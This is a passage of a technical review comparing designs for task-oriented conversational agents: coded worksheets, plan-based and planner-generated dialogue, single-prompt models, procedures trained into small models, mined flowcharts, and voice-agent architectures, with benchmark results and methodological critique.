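The strongest experimental case comes from *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues at Stanford, 2024). Its framework, Genie, is declarative, meaning that the developer describes what the agent must find out and do, and the software works out the order of the conversation.

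A worksheet resembles a form that lists fields, each with a type and a description. It also specifies when a field applies and what actions to run once the form is complete. In a university help desk, the troubleshooting worksheet opens only if the field `student_task` equals "Troubleshoot". Other worksheets describe databases that the agent can search. A field can also hold a search result, so the result of a search for "a romantic restaurant in NYC" can fill the restaurant field of a booking.

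In the notation used earlier, with $w$ for the worksheets, one turn looks like this:

$$d_t = D(u_t, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, w)$$

$$(s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t-1}, d_t, w)$$

$$r_t = G(s_t, a_t, u_t, r_{t-1})$$

A language model performs $D$ and $G$. Detection produces short lines of code. If the agent has asked how many units a student wants to take and the student says 3, the output is `course.course_num_units=3`. $P$ is a program that runs these lines to update the state, makes any database queries, and picks the agent acts. An act can report a result, confirm a value, say a fixed sentence, propose a new task or ask for a field. The program works through a fixed order of priority:

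1. If the user asked a question, report the answer, or ask for a detail that the search needs.
2. Confirm newly filled fields that require it, and run the actions attached to the others.
3. Run the actions of any worksheet that is now complete.
4. Ask for the first required field that is still empty.

The model then puts the chosen acts into words. Only an instruction in the prompt tells it to keep to those acts, and no code checks the reply. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tighter link, in which a formal description of the domain determines the class of the next utterance and a model fine-tuned for those classes writes it.

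The first of Joshi and colleagues' two evaluations used StarV2, a benchmark of task conversations in which a system must choose the agent's next act. GPT-4 Turbo on its own received the procedure in plain language, the list of possible acts and the benchmark's conversation state. It scored 55.1 out of 100 on banking, 42.7 on trip directions and 82.5 on trivia. Genie with the same model scored 82.5, 83.4 and 92.7. Since GPT-4 Turbo on its own already had the state, most of this gap probably comes from having code choose the act. Genie with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, also beat GPT-4 Turbo on its own in all three domains.

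For the second evaluation, Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people to book a restaurant, submit a support ticket or enroll in two courses. They randomly assigned each person to Genie or to GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, which lets a model request that a program run a named function. Both agents had the same tool for searching the databases. The researchers then read and judged the conversations.

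| | Restaurant | Support ticket | Course enrollment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who reached their goal, Genie | 91.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Users who reached their goal, GPT-4 Turbo alone | 54.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Acts that followed the developer's policy, Genie | 92.5% | 82.5% | 92.9% |
| Acts that followed the developer's policy, GPT-4 Turbo alone | 57.7% | 67.6% | 77.8% |

Across the three tasks, 82.8% of Genie's users reached their goal, compared with 21.8% of those using GPT-4 Turbo alone. GPT-4 Turbo made up information in 16 of 31 conversations. It also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations. It did worst on the support ticket task, which had 18 conditions to follow, compared with two or three in the other tasks.

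With only about ten conversations per task for the model working alone, the individual percentages are rough, but a gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger problem is that the study used an old model, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The study shows that coded rules can help a model that follows instructions poorly, but it can't show that much stronger models still need them. Two later studies, by Balaji and colleagues and by Dennis and colleagues, ran head-to-head tests on whole procedures.

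The sample conversations also show a drawback of the fixed priorities. In one that Joshi and colleagues present as a good example, a student asks a string of questions about courses, and the agent ends nearly every answer by asking for the details of the courses the student wants to take, because that field is still empty and Step 4 tells it to ask. In a bad example, the agent lists five computer vision courses, including CS 432. When the student asks about CS 432 a few turns later, the agent replies that it was not in the list. Genie discards old search results to keep the state small, and its model calls see only the previous exchange, so the list was probably no longer available. A single model with the whole transcript would still have had the list.

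### Intentions that survive a failed sentence

Genie's program prompts the user for a field because the field is empty. It has no representation of what the user is ultimately trying to do. Cohen, who co-wrote the 1979 plan-based theory of speech acts, considers that representation the most important part. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (Cohen, 2018) argues that a neural network trained on recorded conversations can imitate a dialogue but cannot participate in one. One chatbot of the period said it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did.

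Examples like that are less convincing now, because current models seldom contradict themselves so quickly. Cohen's main argument does not depend on them. Participants in a conversation have intentions, and an intention is a commitment to act and, if the attempt fails, to try again as long as success still seems possible. A system that does this needs to keep its goal separate from the sentence it used to pursue that goal, so that it still has the goal to act on if the sentence fails.

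Cohen illustrates this with a user who asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing. The literal answer is the name of a theatre. A plan-based system infers that people who ask where a film is showing usually want to watch it there, which requires a ticket. If the showing has sold out, that plan will fail, so the system drops it but keeps the higher goal of seeing the film, looks for another showing with tickets available, and offers to buy them.

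Cohen makes a related complaint about slot-filling, which in its standard design expects the user to supply each value. When the system asks what time they want to eat, a user may reply, "what's the earliest time available?" The system offers 6 pm, the user says that is too early, and they settle on 7. Here the system proposes values and the user accepts or rejects them. Cohen thinks any exchange should count as long as the system ends up knowing when the user wants to eat.

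The argument establishes that something has to persist after a failed attempt, but not that it must be an explicit plan in a separate program. A language model has its own failed sentence in the transcript and can try another. Cohen's paper, a short position piece about a prototype, contains no experiment testing whether explicit plans do better. An explicit plan does give the system something to consult when a user asks "why did you say that?" Cohen and Galescu used the approach in Eva, which infers the user's plan, looks for obstacles and plans its own speech acts to help, without a prepared script. With Shvo, they published a fuller framework for such systems in December 2025.

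### Planners that write the dialogue graph

Eva's planner works during the conversation, whereas *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, by Muise and colleagues, describes using a planner beforehand to produce a complete graph of the conversation. The designer lists the variables the agent tracks and the actions it can take. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and a set of possible outcomes. When the agent asks for a traveller's destination, for example, the user may name a valid place, no longer want the trip, or say something the system cannot interpret. The planner then works out what the agent should do after every outcome of every action.

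To keep planning manageable, the planner tracks only whether the agent knows the destination, and a separate program stores the city. A variable can also be "maybe known". For example, if a customer's profile gives a Boston address, the agent asks the customer to confirm Boston as the starting point instead of asking where the trip starts.

A planner can generate a dialogue graph much larger than the specification the designer writes. For an agent that inspects a car with four parts, the designer specifies 7 actions and 8 variables, and the planner generates a graph of 63 nodes and 272 edges in 0.023 seconds. With one, two, three and four parts, the graph has 7, 15, 31 and 63 nodes, which is $2^{n+2} - 1$ for $n$ parts, while each extra part adds one action and one variable to the specification. In an agent that recommends credit cards, a third card adds one action and two variables, and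 the graph grows from 58 nodes to 482.

These measurements cover graph size and software speed. Muise and colleagues did not test the agents in conversations with users. The short specification is readable, but a person cannot check a graph with 482 nodes and 1,857 edges by eye, so the researchers built a viewer that traces a conversation through it.

The method also has trouble with the repeated attempts that Cohen cares about. Planners of this kind assume fairness, meaning that if the agent repeats an action often enough, every listed outcome will eventually occur. This is not true of people, since someone who won't give a phone number will not give it on the tenth request. The planner could still treat asking again as a sound plan, so the designer has to add a condition that stops the agent from repeating the question.

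### The cost of writing the rules

One objection to all of these designs is that somebody has to write the structure, which has held the approach back before. In *Cogent* (2018), Galescu, Teng and colleagues, who work in the plan-based tradition, attributed slow progress on complex tasks to the lack of generic toolkits. Earlier commercial tools also needed example sentences for every intent and handwritten paths for every turn the conversation might take.

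Much of that work is no longer needed. In Rasa's newer system, a money transfer is a "flow" with three steps: collect the recipient, collect the amount, start the transfer. The developer adds the type of each value and the wording of each question, and writes no training examples. Bocklisch and colleagues built a banking assistant twice, once with flows and once in Rasa's older style, with intents. The new version took 1,169 lines of code and data and passed 68 of 71 test conversations, while the old one took 1,713 lines and passed 34. Rasa was testing its own product, and the developers could see the test conversations while writing both versions.

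Language models can also write some of the specifications these systems need. Besides the domain descriptions of Maraev and colleagues, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes models that turn a plain-language request into a formal planning problem and repair it before an ordinary planner solves it. This could remove much of the need for specialist skill in planner-generated dialogue, although the paper is about planning in general. In *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, 2026), a model turns a manager's description of a business aim into a weighted list of things to find out from website visitors. Code rejects a list with missing fields or duplicate entries, and a person approves it before the agent uses it.

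So structure takes much less effort to build than it did, but the evidence does not show that the effort is small compared with writing one long prompt. Bocklisch and colleagues compare one staged system with another, and Joshi and colleagues do not measure the effort against a single prompt either.

### Users who leave the script

The other standard objection, that rules break as soon as the user does something unexpected, is fair for older systems, in which the designer had to foresee each detour. Newer designs handle detours separately from the task. In Rasa's system, a flow describes only the expected path, and a set of built-in repair patterns handles corrections, interruptions, cancellations and asides for every flow.

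The language model reads the conversation and outputs commands from a short fixed list. If a user making a transfer corrects the amount to $45 and asks for their balance, the model outputs one command to change the amount and another to start the balance flow. Code puts the balance flow on top of a stack, runs it, and returns to the transfer. The list also includes a command for ambiguous messages. When a user types only "card", the model can use it to name the three flows that might fit, and the system asks whether the user wants to freeze, unfreeze or cancel the card. The robot-teaching agent of Garcia and colleagues had no such command to use when a user said "I'm done".

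Keeping rules outside the model does not by itself let users give information in any order. Joshi and colleagues wrote two restaurant-booking programs in NeMo Guardrails, another framework that combines scripted flows with a language model. Both programs succeeded in all ten runs when the user simply asked to book a restaurant, but failed in all ten when the user gave the restaurant, date and time in the opening message. The model often replied that it could not make bookings. NeMo Guardrails' own developers might have written better programs than a competing team did, but Genie lets users fill fields in any order and asks for whatever is missing.

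Repair also depends on an accurate record, and a language model can still introduce errors into it. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) describes a counselling system in which a model rewrites the whole state after each client utterance. The model sometimes dropped old entries or added duplicates, so the developers used code to identify what had changed and merge only those changes into the old state.

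González and Díaz restrict the model more tightly. A goal such as learning the visitor's budget starts at 0 and changes to 1, meaning complete, only if something the visitor wrote supports it. It can never return to 0. In 34 scripted conversations with 119 visitor turns, the system never broke the rule against going back, but the complete state was correct after only 84.9% of turns. The remaining errors were ones the rule permits, such as marking a goal complete too early or too late. The rule also blocks some legitimate changes. If a visitor gives a budget and later withdraws it, the goal stays complete, and the agent has no reason to ask again.

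## The case for letting one language model produce the whole reply

Supporters of single-model generation think a staged agent loses information at every handover between stages. For example, a visitor may withdraw a budget that González and Díaz's agent has already marked complete. The visitor's words are still in the transcript, and a model that reads it can act on them without a rule for the case. Supporters also think that each added stage is another thing that can fail, and that developers needed stages only while language models were weak.

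Dennis and colleagues make the strongest claim. They tested a prompt containing a whole procedure against an orchestrator and concluded that frontier models, the most capable ones available, "may have outgrown the scaffolding". They limit this claim to conversations that follow a known procedure, and allow that weaker models, agents that work with databases, and systems that combine several models may still benefit from an orchestrator. "Outgrown" also implies a trend, but they tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. To show a trend, they would have had to test a series of older and newer models.

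### From joint training to prompting

SimpleTOD, a 2020 model by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, writes a state and an action before each reply. On MultiWOZ, it gave users every detail they asked for in 70.1% of conversations, 9.7 points more than the previous best system. Much of its ability came from pretraining on general text. The same network got the conversation state right on 55% of turns with pretraining and 16% without it.

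When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained three separate models, one each for the state, the action and the reply, the overall score was nearly the same as that of SimpleTOD, their single model. The results therefore show that one model can do the work of several, but not that passing results between separate models hurts performance.

Later researchers dropped the special training. In 2024, Xu and colleagues published AutoTOD, which gives a general language model a description of each task and lets it choose its own actions. They criticized staged systems for accumulating errors and generalizing poorly. *AgentTOD* (2025), which shares an author with AutoTOD, objects that such systems always extract the user's goal, query a database and then reply, in that order. If the user says "thanks, that's all", no query is needed. A request for a hotel near the restaurant the user has just booked may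 need two queries, because the system must look up the restaurant's address before searching for hotels.

Zhang adds that developers have one model to design, train and monitor instead of four, and that this model needs fewer labelled conversations because much of what it learns comes from pretraining.

### How errors accumulate across stages

The usual argument against stages is a multiplication. Suppose detection is right 95% of the time, the state update 97% and the decision rule 98%, and that errors in one have nothing to do with errors in another. The chance that all three are right on a given turn is

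$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 0.903$$

and the chance of ten such turns in a row is

$$0.903^{10} \approx 0.36$$

So three components that each look reliable would get through only about a third of ten-turn conversations without a mistake.

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation makes assumptions that real conversations violate, including that errors are independent. Within a single turn, this assumption makes little difference, since 90% of turns would be right if the three kinds of error never fell on the same turn and 95% would be right if they overlapped as much as possible. Over ten turns it matters a great deal, because errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations. Suppose the system gets 99% of turns right with the 80% of callers who are easy to understand, but only 55.5% with everyone else. The average is still 90.3%, but about 72% of ten-turn conversations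 now contain no mistake.

People also often notice mistakes and correct them, which the calculation leaves out. If an uncorrected mistake has an 80% chance of being corrected on each later turn, the stored record is accurate after about 89% of turns, however long the conversation gets (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.097). Correction comes too late if the mistake has already caused something irreversible, such as a payment.

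Multiplying accuracies can greatly underestimate how often a conversation succeeds, as SimpleTOD's results show. Its conversation state was exactly right on about 55% of turns, which would give five correct turns in a row only 5% of the time. Yet it gave users everything they asked for in 71% of conversations on a corrected version of MultiWOZ. A larger version tracked the state slightly better but succeeded less often, at 62%. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues saw some early errors in the state disappear once later turns supplied more context. The 55% is also a harsh measure, because a misspelt restaurant name counts as an error and some of the reference answers were wrong.

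Using code for some stages, as Genie does, also reduces the errors that build up over a conversation. If only detection can fail, at a rate of 5%, the chance of ten correct turns in a row is 60%, compared with 36% if two stages each fail 5% of the time.

A single model also makes mistakes, because it still has to understand the user, remember what they said and choose what to do. An error in any of these can spoil the reply. A model that gets 90.3% of turns right has the same 36% chance of ten correct turns, even though it has no stages. In the tests by Dennis and colleagues, the model with the whole procedure in its prompt failed on 0.5% of technical-support conversations, 5% of insurance claims and 11.5% of travel bookings. The multiplication is a good reason not to add model calls to a pipeline carelessly, but a developer has to measure error rates to know which design makes fewer mistakes.

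### Showing the model one step at a time

An orchestrator may also do harm when all of its parts work, by leaving information out of the prompt. In Dennis and colleagues' travel procedure, an early step lists the details the agent must gather. The instructions for the last decision, when the customer gives a final response, do not repeat the list. If the customer wants a change, the agent's only instruction at that point is to address it.

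Suppose the customer says at this point that a friend is coming too. An agent with the whole procedure has a reason to check whether the plan and the budget still work, because the procedure requires the number of travellers before the agent offers any options. An agent with only the current instructions might just add the friend and ask for confirmation. Dennis and colleagues argue that an orchestrator fragments the model's reasoning in this way, so that each reply suits its step but the whole conversation is less coherent. The step's instructions can also clash with the conversation, for instance by telling the agent to ask for something the user has already given.

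The orchestrator still leaves the model some context, however. It stores the full history, and the model's instructions for the early step are to decide "based on the conversation so far", so the model should be able to use what the customer has said. The instructions also list special requirements as helpful to know. The model knows what comes next because its instructions are to present options once it has the required details.

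The sample conversations that Dennis and colleagues print give their argument only partial support.

- **Travel.** They blame the orchestrator for losing track of whether a budget of €2,600 was per person or for the whole group. But the simulated customer had just written "€2600 total for 4 people", and the agent was repeating it.
- **Zoom support.** They credit the single model with finding that the browser lacked permission to use the microphone. The orchestrated agent suggested the same check, and its simulated user answered that the browser already had permission.
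- **Insurance.** The orchestrated agent asked again for information the customer had given and never reached a settlement. This does fit the argument, although an orchestrator that simply chose the wrong step would produce the same behaviour.

The experiment also changes two things at once. The orchestrated model gets one step at a time, and extra model calls choose that step. Testing fragmentation alone would require giving the model the whole procedure and having the orchestrator mark the current step.

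### Training the procedure into a small model

Keeping a whole procedure in the prompt has costs. The developer pays to send it with every call, needs a frontier model to follow it, and reveals it to the company that runs the model. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, try to avoid these costs by moving the procedure into a small model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They use an orchestrator-like process only to produce the training conversations:

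1. They write the procedure as a graph of steps and branches. The three graphs cover travel booking and Zoom support, with 14 steps each, and insurance claims, with 55.
2. A program picks a path through the graph and a scenario, such as a destination, a budget and a type of customer.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a conversation along that path, one turn at a time. For each turn it receives the instructions for that step and the conversation so far.
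4. They train a small open model on the finished conversations, which contain no step labels.
5. In use, the small model gets a one-line prompt such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant". It never receives the procedure, and no orchestrator runs.

The model has to learn the procedure from patterns in the conversations. The insurance graph has 2,381 paths, not counting loops, and the training set had 2,700 conversations, an average of just over one per path. So the model must combine pieces of paths it has seen separately.

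Dennis and colleagues ran 200 simulated conversations for each system and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then GPT-4.1 scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. On travel booking, a tuned model with 3 billion parameters beat the same model under an orchestrator by about 0.2 points on four of the five criteria. Dennis and colleagues present this as a comparison of architectures, but only the tuned model had learned from the 1,912 conversations written by a much stronger model. Tuning both would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the orchestrator.

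On the other two procedures, a tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored between 87% and 98% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with the procedure in its prompt. The lowest figure was for accuracy on Zoom support, which requires knowledge of the product. These percentages slightly overstate the small model's relative performance because the scale starts at 1, not 0.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 under an orchestrator depends on the judge. These are the average scores for completing the procedure:

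| | Tuned small model, Claude as judge | Orchestrated Claude, Claude as judge | Tuned small model, GPT-4.1 as judge | Orchestrated Claude, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 4.11 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Zoom support | 4.50 | 4.62 | 4.49 | 4.60 |
| Insurance claims | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.16 | 4.64 |

The small model roughly ties with a model about 70 times its size when Claude is the judge. When GPT-4.1 is the judge, the small model trails on all three procedures, though it still leads on consistency in Zoom support and insurance.

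Dennis and colleagues also count conversations that scored 3 or less for completing the procedure as failures. On travel booking, the tuned model failed in 5.5% of conversations and the orchestrated Claude in 24%. They attribute the 24% to choosing wrong branches in the procedure, an error that a model without an orchestrator cannot make in the same way. But the small untuned model also ran under an orchestrator that chose branches, and it failed in only 4.5%. Much of the gap must therefore come from something specific to the orchestrated Claude agent or to how the judge scored it.

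Claude with the procedure in its prompt cost 128 times as much per conversation as the tuned model for travel, 296 times as much for Zoom support and 462 times as much for insurance. Cheaper tokens account for a factor of about 65, since the small model runs on a rented graphics processor. Shorter prompts account for the rest, and this saving grows with the length of the procedure.

The factor of 65 assumes a processor busy with 64 conversations at once. At the quoted $2.50 an hour, a reserved processor costs $60 a day even if nobody calls, about as much as 450 travel conversations with Claude. A business with fewer conversations a day than that would save nothing. The provider of the frontier model still sees the procedure, because its model writes the training conversations.

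### Flowcharts built from recorded conversations

*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the procedure in the prompt, where a person can read it. Its method builds the procedure as a flowchart from recorded customer-service conversations, so no one has to write it by hand.

Most recorded conversations resemble one another, so the method begins by choosing a small set that still contains every intent. Let $S_i$ be the intents in conversation $i$, and let $c_i$ be its cost, which is either 1 or its number of utterances. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the method keeps the conversation and 0 if it does not. The method then looks for the cheapest set that covers everything:

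$$\text{minimize } \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i:\, \iota \in S_i} x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every intent } \iota$$

For MultiWOZ, this reduced 9,906 conversations to 43.

A small language model then goes through the chosen conversations in pairs, each a customer's utterance and the agent's answer. It labels each pair with a domain such as hotels, an intent such as "inquire price", and a node type, such as making a decision or giving information. If the chart already has a node for that intent, the method reuses it. Otherwise it adds a node and connects it to the previous one. The charts can contain loops, so an agent can ask again after an invalid answer. A staged system also uses intents and domains, but here the model assigns them once, while building the chart, instead of on every turn of a live conversation.

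Hong and colleagues checked the charts by trying to match 50 conversations per domain to paths through them. Between 80% and 92% of conversations followed at least one complete path, compared with 76% to 92% for charts drawn by trained annotators. This measure only tests whether a chart matches what human agents did, so a chart that omits an identity check because agents often skipped it would still score well. A company with rules to enforce would therefore need somebody to compare the chart with those rules.

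At run time, the prompt contains the flowcharts and the details needed for actions such as database queries. It also tells the model to name the node it has reached on every turn. This resembles the written state in StateAct, with no outside program to check it. Hong and colleagues tested this prompt with GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 write 500 conversations per domain along paths through the charts, and used them to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which still received the flowchart in its prompt. Their MultiWOZ results, with figures for earlier systems, were:

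| System | Offered a correct place | Gave every detail requested | Made the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD, one trained model | 84.4% | 70.1% | not reported |
| AutoTOD, one prompted model (GPT-4) | 87.2% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| ProTOD, staged (GPT-3.5) | 91.7% | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Flowchart in the prompt (GPT-3.5) | 88.3% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Flowchart in the prompt (tuned Llama) | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.7% |

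ProTOD (Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses separate model-based components to track the state, find information and plan. It is the fairest comparison for the GPT-3.5 version of the flowchart prompt because it uses the same model. The flowchart prompt beat it by 1.3 points on requested details and 4.4 on bookings, but lost by 3.4 on offering a correct place. Hong and colleagues think their charts capture the overall logic of a task better than the fine detail of matching a restaurant to a request. The ranking was similar on SGD, a second set of conversations, but no system gave every requested detail more than 27% of the time. These results suggest that one model with a good chart can match a staged system, but they don't show a clear advantage over it.

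Hong and colleagues then ran a three-month trial in Mandarin. Their system called bank customers to prompt repayment and ask how much they could repay. They built 12 flowcharts from more than 30,000 conversations at four Chinese banks, and tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,800 synthetic conversations. Ten banking experts judged 125 calls by this system and 125 by each of three commercial systems: a rule-based system, a scripted chat flow, and an orchestrated agent built with Dify, a commercial toolkit.

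The flowchart system completed the most calls, and experts rated more of its calls exemplary than any other system's. The systems with fixed workflows responded faster and were more accurate, which matters in calls about debt. The trial compared whole products, so part of the flowchart system's lead may come from its training on conversations about the same kind of work.

### When the procedure changes

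The main objection to storing a procedure in a model's weights is that nobody can edit it there. Zhang describes a restaurant bot that learned to take table reservations and then started getting questions about delivery. Zhang argues that because businesses keep changing, no single round of training can prepare a model for everything, however much data it uses. Zhang's method handles new tasks by describing them in the prompt, without retraining the model, so a developer can add delivery by editing the description.

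Dennis and colleagues agree that every change to the procedure means retraining from scratch, but say that retraining is quick. They estimate 15 to 30 minutes to generate about 1,600 new conversations, 10 to 15 minutes to train the model on eight high-end processors, and about 5 minutes to check it on 50 scenarios, for a total of 30 to 50 minutes. With a single processor, an update takes three to four hours. The initial setup costs $50 to $80.

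This answers the complaint about time better than the complaint about risk. Dennis and colleagues timed the process, but they do not report changing a procedure and measuring how well the retrained model followed it. The 1,600 conversations in the estimate are also fewer than they used in any of their three experiments. Retraining could alter the model's behaviour on steps that nobody meant to change, and a check on 50 scenarios is a weak safeguard because it would have a 36% chance of missing a fault that appears in 2% of conversations ($0.98^{50}$).

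Hong and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem, because a developer can add a node to the flowchart in the prompt. They list this as an advantage but did not test whether their tuned model follows a node missing from its training data. The prompt-only version with GPT-3.5 is at less risk of ignoring a new node, because it was not tuned on an older flowchart.

How much this matters depends on how often and how urgently the procedure has to change. A travel agency that revises its booking steps twice a year can accept a four-hour retraining run. An insurer that has to withdraw a type of cover this afternoon would do better with a prompt or a coded rule, which it can edit in minutes.

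## The case for talking and planning at the same time

The staged agent and the single model both wait for the user to finish, compute, and then reply. A three-second wait does little harm in a typed chat, but on the phone the caller hears silence, may think the line has dropped, and may start speaking again while the agent is still working on the last request. Some researchers, most of them building voice agents, therefore think the problem is running the steps one after another. They want a fast component to talk while a slower one keeps the state and plans.

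### Three layers in a robot

The precedent for talking and planning at the same time is the three-layer architecture that Gat describes for robots. One layer keeps no state, one keeps memory and one makes predictions, and each runs as its own process.

- The **controller** connects sensors to motors in tight loops, such as following a wall. Each pass must finish within a short, fixed time. Anything the controller stores must soon expire, so a wrong entry can only do harm briefly.
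- The **sequencer** chooses which of these behaviours should run now, and remembers what has happened so far. It must not do anything slow, which usually rules out searching through possible plans.
- The **deliberator** does the slow work, such as planning a route. The robot may change behaviour several times before an answer arrives.

Alfred, a robot in a 1993 contest, had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but did not know its starting position. Its controller followed walls and slowed down near obstacles, while its sequencer recorded the turns it made. After each turn, the deliberator compared this record with the map until only one position fitted, and then planned a route. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person wrote its contest code in three days.

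Layers also let each part work without all the information the others hold. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section on agent design, describes a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of named places to visit. The top layer gives the middle layer only a pair of coordinates and a time limit. The middle layer steers around obstacles and reports whether the robot arrived.

According to Gat, "fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If the planner were quick enough, or the world slow enough, the planner could run inside the controller, which would be sense-plan-act again. The argument for layers therefore depends on how long planning takes, which keeps changing for language models.

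### The same layers in a conversation

Gat did not write about speech, but the layers correspond roughly to three jobs in a voice agent.

| Layer | What it stores | In a robot | In a voice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | nothing, or something that soon expires | following a wall | stopping when the caller interrupts |
| Sequencer | memory of the past | the turns made so far | which questions are open and which request is current |
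| Deliberator | predictions | a route through the maze | working out how to rebook a flight |

Gat's architecture fits voice agents only loosely. A speech model that handles turn-taking usually has the conversation in its input, so it is not stateless. Voice researchers also tend to cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and many of their systems have two parts. In these systems, neither part is clearly responsible for tracking the progress of the task, which Gat assigns to the sequencer.

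The fast job, deciding when to speak and when to stay silent, is harder than it sounds. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks with a simulated caller, exchanging audio in 200-millisecond slices so that both sides could talk at once. In one call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the agent said "Hello!" over the caller's opening sentence. When the caller later interrupted with "Jigsaw first," the agent correctly stopped speaking but then said nothing for five seconds. It also replied when the caller said "Give me a moment" to somebody else, though it correctly kept talking through an "mm-hmm". These decisions need little reasoning, but the agent has to make each one within a fraction of a second.

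### Chains and speech-to-speech models

Most voice agents have one of two designs. In a chain, often called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. A chain differs from a staged architecture because its stages convert between sound and text. The language model in the middle can work from a single prompt, with no separate detection or stored state.

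*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) compared seven chains, three speech-to-speech models, and two hybrids that take in audio directly but use a separate synthesiser. Each system handled 213 simulated calls, such as a call to rebook a flight, five times each.

The speech-to-speech models were much better at speaking at the right moment, scoring 0.82 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the chains scored 0.28 to 0.58. The gap was small only for the strongest chains, and only on more specific measures such as how often the agent answered on time. The more accurate chains were slower. The three most accurate took more than five seconds on average to respond when they had to use a tool. The two that callers would have found most pleasant took under 2.7 seconds but were less accurate.

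A language model judge flagged policy violations in a larger share of conversations for the speech-to-speech models than for the other systems, a difference of 24.6 percentage points. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because an agent that doesn't finish a call has fewer chances to break a rule.

A chain can also go wrong at its first step, transcription. Across the seven chains, accuracy in transcribing key details, such as names and confirmation codes, had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. A correlation across seven systems does not prove that one caused the other, because a developer who chooses a good recogniser may also choose a good language model. The accent tests make a causal link more plausible. When the caller had a French accent, the chains' average task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly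 less accurate. But this test used only one French-accented voice, and Ray and colleagues found that an accent could also lower the scores of speech-to-speech models. One company's model lost 38% of its score, while another's was nearly unaffected.

Bogavelli and colleagues warn that twelve systems are too few to support broad claims about kinds of system. They also used default settings for detecting the end of a turn and left out some common ways of hiding delay, such as speaking before a tool returns its result. Other tests suggest that chains need not be slow. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven voice agents on calls to a fictional bank. The fastest was a chain, with a median response time of 1.19 seconds, and the slowest was a speech-to-speech model, at 15.95 seconds. The chains mostly used a small language model, which helps with speed.

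### Faults at the joins

Some faults in a chain don't come from any single component. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model inside a chain by simulating everything around it in text, including the errors that the other components introduce. It covered seven models on 490 scenarios in seven languages.

One such fault occurs in the program that detects when the caller has finished speaking, which can mistake a pause for the end of a turn and split one sentence into two or three messages. If a caller stops for breath halfway through a tracking number, the model receives two short numbers and has to join them before it looks anything up. In another fault, the speech recogniser gets one digit wrong, and the model calls the right tool with the wrong number.

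The speech synthesiser reads out exactly what the model writes. Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in the Latin alphabet in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, which a Hindi voice cannot pronounce as intended. GPT-5.2 wrote nothing to be spoken on 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls, so the caller would have heard silence. Neither problem would much affect a score that only checks whether the model used the right tool. Six of the seven models earned between 82% and 89% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but their overall scores differed by up to 24 points.

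Mishra and colleagues say their evidence on damaged input is limited. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios included any, of which 43 had split messages and 10 had recognition errors. The test also leaves out sound and timing, so it shows how a model handles a split sentence but not how often real systems split one.

### Giving the slow work to a second model

A speech-to-speech model avoids these joins, but until recently it was much worse at completing tasks. In March 2026, Ray and colleagues found that three such models completed 31% to 51% of the τ-Voice tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, which worked in text and could reason before responding, completed 85%.

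One response is to keep the speech model for talking and give the rest to a stronger text model. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. A full-duplex model can listen while it speaks.

1. The caller asks, "What is the weather in New York?" The speech model produces a special token meaning that the question needs a tool.
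2. It says something like "Let me pull that up." This takes about a second, which gives the recogniser time to finish the transcript.
3. The program sends the transcript to the text model, which calls the weather tool and writes an answer.
4. The program inserts the answer into the speech model's input, and the speech model repeats it word for word.

The speech model correctly handed over 92% to 97% of the requests that needed a tool. But in this design it stays silent while the tool runs, so planning and talking overlap less than the name suggests. In a test on recordings of real speakers, including their pauses and corrections, the version with the largest text model completed 48% of tasks, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. It used filler phrases in 83% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-Realtime, and interrupted in 51%, compared with 13.5%. The filler is deliberate, but the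 interruptions happen when the speaker hesitates and the speech model says something like "Okay, I am here."

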